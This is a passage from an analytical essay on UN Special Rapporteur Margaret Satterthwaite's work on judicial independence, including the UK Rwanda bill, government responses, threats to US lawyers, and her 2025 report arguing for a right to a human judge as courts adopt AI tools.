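The experts mainly objected that judges would have to treat Rwanda as safe "regardless of any evidence to the contrary before them" (Law Society of Ireland, *Rwanda bill sparks UN judicial concerns*, 2024). Deciding facts on the evidence is a basic part of a judge's work, but under the bill Parliament would dictate this finding, now and in the future. The experts also objected that the bill would stop British courts from applying interim measures of the European Court of Human Rights, which are urgent orders to prevent irreparable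 harm while a case is pending. They called these provisions an interference with judicial independence and a violation of international law.

The government's public defence relied on the treaty. James Cleverly, the home secretary, said that it answered the Supreme Court's concerns, was binding in international law, and ensured that nobody sent to Rwanda would be returned to danger. In its legal position paper, *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Bill 2023* (2023), the government also pointed to the cost of illegal migration. It estimated that housing asylum seekers could cost £32 million a day by 2026, and said that people arriving in small boats were coming from countries that were already safe.

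These arguments were mostly about whether Rwanda was safe and whether the policy was necessary, while the experts' objection was about who should decide. Even if the treaty had made Rwanda safe in 2024, a judge could not have considered evidence that the treaty had later broken down. The Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, added that the government did not know whether the treaty's safeguards were working yet.

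Despite the letter, Parliament passed the bill on 23 April 2024, including the requirement to treat Rwanda as safe, and it received royal assent two days later. A new government took office in July and scrapped the policy. Satterthwaite and other experts welcomed the decision in ReliefWeb's *Experts welcome announcement to end UK-Rwanda asylum partnership* (2024), though it resulted mainly from the change of government.

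### How governments have responded

Chile responded more constructively than most governments. Satterthwaite had recommended separating the Supreme Court's administrative work from its judicial work. A few months after her visit, the government introduced a constitutional reform to do this and to create a council for nominating judges. It told the Human Rights Council that it could not guarantee the bill would pass. Chile was already debating such changes when she arrived, so her report probably helped a reform that had support at home.

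Guatemala's government cooperated with Satterthwaite's visit and welcomed open discussion of her findings. Even so, she reported in June 2025 that the attorney general had charged several Indigenous authorities, and she called for an end to such prosecutions.

A reform in Mexico replaced career judges with judges elected by the public. Satterthwaite said that the process had reportedly been rushed, with too little consultation and a low turnout, and that elections risk making judges political. Mexico's delegation replied that judicial independence depends on structural reform and public participation. Cuba also defended elected judges, saying that assemblies in each territory choose them and that the judges answer only to the law.

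She answers this kind of argument by saying that international standards favour non-political selection because it puts competence first. But she has acknowledged that states have wide latitude in organising their courts. She urged Mexico to adopt clear criteria for nominating qualified candidates, which was a more realistic request than asking it to abandon elections.

On 12 October 2025 the International Association of Judges gave her its Judicial Independence Award. It also honoured Norma Lucía Piña Hernández, the former president of Mexico's Supreme Court, who had opposed the reform. Satterthwaite had addressed the association a year earlier (Satterthwaite, 2024, in *66th Annual Meeting of the International Association of Judges*) and had since backed its proposal for an international day of judicial independence. The award is good evidence of her standing among judges, but it does not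 show that governments follow her advice.

Satterthwaite wrote to China in February 2024 about rules that restrict human rights lawyers, according to Lawyers for Lawyers' *UN Special rapporteur condemns China's targeting of human rights lawyers* (2024). At the Council in June 2025, China said that it protected judges from interference, consulted lawyers through a formal mechanism, and let them report violations of their rights. But in January 2026 she said that the pattern of repression alleged in 2015, when police targeted more than 300 lawyers and activists, appeared to persist.

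Satterthwaite wrote to the president of Kiribati, a small Pacific state, after the government tried to deport David Lambourne, an Australian judge married to the leader of the opposition, and suspended the country's senior judges, leaving it without a working court of appeal. She expressed "serious alarm" in September 2023. In April 2024, a court in Kiribati ruled that the government could not deport Lambourne.

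### Threats to lawyers in the United States

Satterthwaite devoted most of her statement for the International Day of the Endangered Lawyer, on 24 January 2026, to her own country. In *UN Expert*, Satterthwaite (2026) accused the Trump administration of punishing lawyers it considered disloyal. It had dismissed the military's top lawyers, nearly 100 immigration judges, and dozens of prosecutors who had worked on cases against the president or his supporters. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, not the independent federal judiciary, so the government has more power over them than over other judges.

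The president had also issued orders against particular law firms, barring their lawyers from government buildings and removing their security clearances. The administration gave reasons for some of its actions, calling the firms' diversity policies discriminatory. The defence secretary reportedly said the military lawyers had to be removed so that they would not put up "roadblocks" to the president's orders.

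Satterthwaite replied that military lawyers are there to make sure orders are lawful. She also argued that the measures against firms could harm their clients, because a defendant cannot have the lawyer of their choice if that lawyer is barred from entering the courthouse or reading the secret evidence. Much of her factual account comes from press reports and court documents, but the orders are public, and her objection to them does not depend on disputed facts.

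Some firms made deals with the administration, promising hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of free legal work for causes it favoured. Others sued and won rulings that the actions against them were unconstitutional.

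## How her UN mandate came to address artificial intelligence, and what she argued

When the Human Rights Council appointed Satterthwaite in October 2022, she told NYU Law that pressing problems included "pressure to implement untested algorithmic decision tools". OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, so she was probably thinking of older software, such as the programs some American courts used to score a defendant's risk of reoffending.

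In her first report, in April 2023, Satterthwaite listed AI, along with disinformation and online attacks on judges, as a digital challenge to judicial independence. She promised to study biased data, privacy and the auditing of AI systems, and to ask when courts could lawfully use AI. She did not mention a right to a human judge in that passage.

Others at the UN also recognized that AI could threaten judicial independence. The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General for a report that would cover digital technology in the justice system. *Human rights in the administration of justice* (United Nations, 2024) cites Satterthwaite's concerns and explains that a government could influence a court by choosing the data used to train the court's AI system or by shaping the system's design. Satterthwaite later drew on this report.

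She opened her own inquiry on 2 April 2025 and gave people a month to respond, according to The Advocates for Human Rights. The European Criminal Bar Association (2025) reproduces her questions in its reply. She asked how judges used AI, whether courts built or bought their tools, whether judges were losing skills, and whether chatbots helped people without lawyers.

Between 24 April and 2 May she held four online meetings with judges, covering Latin America, Europe and North America, Asia and Oceania, and Africa. The International Association of Judges' *On line meetings with the UN Special Rapporteur* records broad agreement that AI was useful for translation and transcription but could not do a judge's "sensitive and nuanced work". Judges have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Satterthwaite also consulted UNESCO experts and people who build legal tools for the public, but her report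 cites no consultation with litigants.

Amnesty International, where Satterthwaite had worked in the 1990s, sent a submission titled *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Systems* (2025). It warned that risk scores reproduce discrimination in police records, and that defendants often cannot examine how a commercial product reached its result. It also criticized the European Union's AI Act for only briefly mentioning automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without critically checking it. Satterthwaite's report discusses many of the same issues but does not cite the submission.

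### From an independent court to a human judge

*Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a thematic report dated 16 July, starts from the right to an independent and impartial tribunal in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. That right is absolute, so a state cannot compromise it to work faster or save money. The right also rules out improper influence on judges from any source.

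AI gives outsiders a new way to influence judges. In China, courts use tools that monitor judges' decisions and encourage judges to conform to the software's output. In Poland, a program assigns cases to judges, but the authorities have not published its code. In a single draw, it gave one judge 56 cases and others few or none. A Warsaw court has asked the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling. Companies can also keep their code and training data secret, so a court may not know what assumptions are built into the software it buys. Satterthwaite's 2024 reports described how politicians and wealthy interests capture courts, and AI tools could help both groups do so.

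She reached two main conclusions. Everyone must have access to a human judge, and judges themselves must decide which tools courts adopt. (She also argued that the right to choose one's lawyer means access to a human lawyer.)

Her conclusion about who chooses the tools follows more directly from her premises than the right to a human judge does. If the danger is outside influence, a system that judges had commissioned, tested and controlled would avoid much of it. Human judges can be captured too, as her earlier work shows. The right to a human judge therefore needs further support, and the report bases this mainly on what judges told her. Some said that family cases call for human understanding, and others that a criminal defendant's dignity requires a person to decide guilt. The report also quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which said in 2025 that the legitimacy of justice rests on the belief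 that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience".

Dignity is the best of these reasons because it does not depend on how well the machine performs. It is also the least developed, and it is easier to apply to a murder trial than to a dispute over a delayed flight.

### Why she doubts that checking is enough

Many courts and governments propose to keep a "human in the loop", with a judge approving what the machine suggests. Satterthwaite thinks this will often fail. A judge cannot look inside an opaque system to see whether it relied on flawed or discriminatory data. Automation bias makes people trust results that look scientific. To be sure that a summary leaves out nothing important, a judge has to read the evidence, so the summary saves no work.

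She also thinks it is very hard to separate helping a judge from influencing the decision. A summary that plays down one piece of evidence may lead the judge to ignore it, and a program that tidies a judgment's wording may change its legal meaning. Over time, judges who rely on such tools may lose the ability to research, draft or even reason without them.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, shares the worry about checking, although he is far keener on AI. In a Sydney lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicted that a judge presented with 1,000 machine decisions would end up approving them under pressure of time and money. His agreement carries some weight because he also told lawyers and judges in the lecture that they must embrace the technology.

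This may get worse as machines improve. The law professor Thomas Smith argues that deferring to reliably better advice is often rational in each case, but that doing so throughout a career may wear away the ability to disagree (Legal Theory Blog, *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency*, 2026). The risk is greater in institutions where people have to explain themselves only when they reject a recommendation.

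Her point about lost time is weaker when checking is quicker than doing the work. Satterthwaite acknowledges that court staff can correct an automatic transcript faster than they can type one, and anyone with a law library can check whether a cited case exists. Her doubts are most convincing for summaries of evidence and suggested outcomes.

### The benefits she grants and what she recommends

Satterthwaite does not oppose AI in courts. Her report describes a Mexican system that puts rulings into plain language and a Nigerian assistant that gives free legal help over WhatsApp in three local languages. Another Nigerian project helps prosecutors assess whether they can release someone awaiting trial, and aims to cut the time from arrest to release from months to days. In a study of legal aid workers who had free access to AI tools, 90 per cent said they had become more productive.

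Her most prominent example is VICTOR, which helps Brazil's Supreme Court assess whether cases are admissible. It does in a few seconds what takes a person 44 minutes on average. She wrote that, with more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment in Brazil, many people think faster adjudication is worth the risks of using AI. She accepted that taking those risks might be justified if the public had full information and a say in the decision, and if the courts had considered simpler solutions.

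This example is limited evidence because VICTOR handles one step in one court, so it can do little about a national backlog, and both figures come from an article published in 2020. A wrong admissibility decision can also end a case before any judge considers its substance. Satterthwaite warns that procedural steps can affect rights as much as final judgments do.

Her main recommendations were:

- Judges should decide whether courts use AI and which tools they use, after running trials and consulting technologists, lawyers and the public.
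- States should uphold the right to a human judge and a human lawyer, and keep ways of reaching the courts that do not require a computer.
- Courts should publish key information about their AI systems so that people can challenge them.
- No one should use predictive analytics as a basis for prosecution or detention.
- Privately owned AI tools should meet the same rules of evidence as traditional forensic methods. American courts have admitted evidence from a gunshot detection system in 200 criminal cases while its developer kept the code secret.
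- Judiciaries should train judges and issue guidelines. In a 2023 UNESCO survey, up to 44 per cent of judges and other justice officials had used AI at work, but only 9 per cent said that their organisation had guidelines.

### Does the treaty require a human?

The Covenant does not say that a judge must be human. Satterthwaite offers this as her own reading, writing that she "considers" or "believes" that the right requires a human judge. States adopted the treaty in 1966, when nobody needed to rule out a machine. Its drafters may have taken human judges for granted or never considered the question.

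The United Nations report notes that the legal scholar Yuval Shany has argued for a *new* right to a human decision. If a new right is needed, existing law may not already contain it. Legislators can also be explicit about such protections, as in European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

Her reading still has respectable support. Vos thinks that an AI can "probably never" be an independent and impartial tribunal under the European Convention on Human Rights, though he acknowledges that some disagree. He would allow machine decisions only if the parties gave free and informed consent.

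Satterthwaite's wording may allow that. She requires "access" to a human judge, and says that people with small claims should not be "required" to give up human adjudication. She does not say whether they may give it up voluntarily, or whether a machine may decide first if a judge can hear an appeal. Consent would be a weak safeguard if the machine's decision were free and immediate and the judge's took three years, because the poorest litigants would be least able to wait.

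A South African judge went further on 31 July 2026. *The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the law firm Webber Wentzel, describes an urgent appeal in Johannesburg over an order keeping two children in their private school. The appellant's lawyers found 11 discrepancies in the lower court's judgment, including a nonexistent authority that it cited five times. Judge Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for that citation but made no finding. He wrote that if a machine had actually decided the case, this would have violated the right to a hearing before a court.

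That remark does not bind other courts, and it has clearer support in South Africa's constitution than it would have in the Covenant. The constitution says that a qualified "woman or man" may become a judicial officer, who must then take an oath.

### Reasoning and errors in 2026

Some of the judges Satterthwaite consulted told her that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. She relays this without questioning it. Their claim is now a poor basis for the right, because current models can work through long arguments in law and mathematics whose steps people can check. Vos notes that commercial legal tools can already supply research and answer the ultimate question in a dispute.

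A better version of the objection is that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. Human judges can also rationalise a decision they reached for other reasons, but they are answerable for it in ways a program is not.

Satterthwaite also cites a study, published in June 2025, in which legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated, or produced false information, between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Models in late 2026 make such mistakes much less often. Vos calls the usual argument from hallucinations "entirely flawed", because anyone who puts their name to a document is responsible for checking it.

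The Johannesburg case complicates his answer. If AI did invent the authority, a judge responsible for checking the judgment failed to do so. Falling error rates weaken Satterthwaite's argument about accuracy but do little to resolve her doubts about supervision, since people check less carefully when a tool is nearly always right.

### The case for machine judges

In November 2026 the lawyer Zoe McCallum published an article saying that she would rather be judged by a robot. *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) summarises her argument that an AI knows all of the law, judges consistently throughout the day, and is less biased than people. Vos also warns against holding machines to a standard that human judges do not meet. He expects litigants to accept machine decisions once these prove at least as reliable as human ones, because they will be cheaper and take minutes instead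 of months or years.

Delay is the most serious problem for Satterthwaite's position. The right to a fair hearing includes being heard without unreasonable delay, so a state that insists on human judges but employs too few of them also violates that right. About a third of the world's prisoners are awaiting trial.

Vos mentions that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of them reportedly without human involvement. That shows people will accept automated decisions about purchases, but eBay, unlike a court, cannot imprison anyone. A closer comparison is the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 for low-value construction disputes argued only on paper. The system drafts the decision and a human arbitrator reviews it.

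Consistency is valuable only if the decisions are right. Satterthwaite cites COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. A biased program can affect every court that uses it, rather than just the cases in one judge's courtroom. But researchers can test a program on thousands of cases and correct it, which is much harder to do with a judge.

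Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that judging cannot be reduced to computation when the law rests on values that people still dispute, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). They point to situations the law did not anticipate, standards too imprecise to settle a case, and cases that require a judge to weigh things with no common measure. Their argument is a good reason to keep people in charge of hard cases and of the law's development, but it does not rule out automating routine cases. Satterthwaite reports that some states are using or considering automated decisions, under a judge's supervision, for air passengers' complaints.

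### What followed the report

Satterthwaite presented the report in New York on 22 October 2025. In Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025), she said that AI should "never be pursued as an end in itself" and that people, particularly judges, must decide how justice systems design and use it. The judges' association that had taken part in her consultations publicised the report in *AI in judicial systems*.

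There is little evidence that her report has changed what courts do. Vos reached a similar view of machine judges the following summer without mentioning it. The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's body on the efficiency of justice, cites her inquiry to show that others use CEPEJ's data. It also makes the same criticism she did, that courts often adopt technology for its own sake.

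CEPEJ lists 176 digital tools for courts and the wider justice system, mostly in Europe. It added 51 of them in 2025, including 33 that support decisions, and had received no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision. So the immediate concern in Europe is how much judges rely on these tools. Countries do not yet systematically collect data on the tools' effects.

A trial in Pakistan could supply some of that evidence. Researchers there are comparing judges who have an AI tool called JudgeGPT with judges who do not. Satterthwaite hoped such studies would measure the speed and quality of judges' work and reveal unexpected risks. She had no results from the trial because it was still running when she wrote her report.

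The right is hard to enforce even where a court recognises it. As Webber Wentzel points out, judges' deliberations are confidential, so a litigant can rarely prove that a machine did the reasoning. Judges in England and Wales are not generally obliged by guidance to disclose their use of AI, but under Council of Europe guidelines from December 2025, parties have a right to know which parts of a decision generative AI helped with. South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to disclose any material contribution by AI.

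The European Criminal Bar Association had asked Satterthwaite for a similar rule. Her recommendation that courts publish information about their AI systems does not go as far, because it would not reveal that a judge had privately consulted a chatbot. A duty to disclose such use would make the right she proposes easier to enforce.

Her later inquiries have covered other subjects. In December 2025 she asked for submissions on judicial appointments, according to The Advocates for Human Rights, and in May 2026 she asked for submissions on justice systems and the climate crisis.
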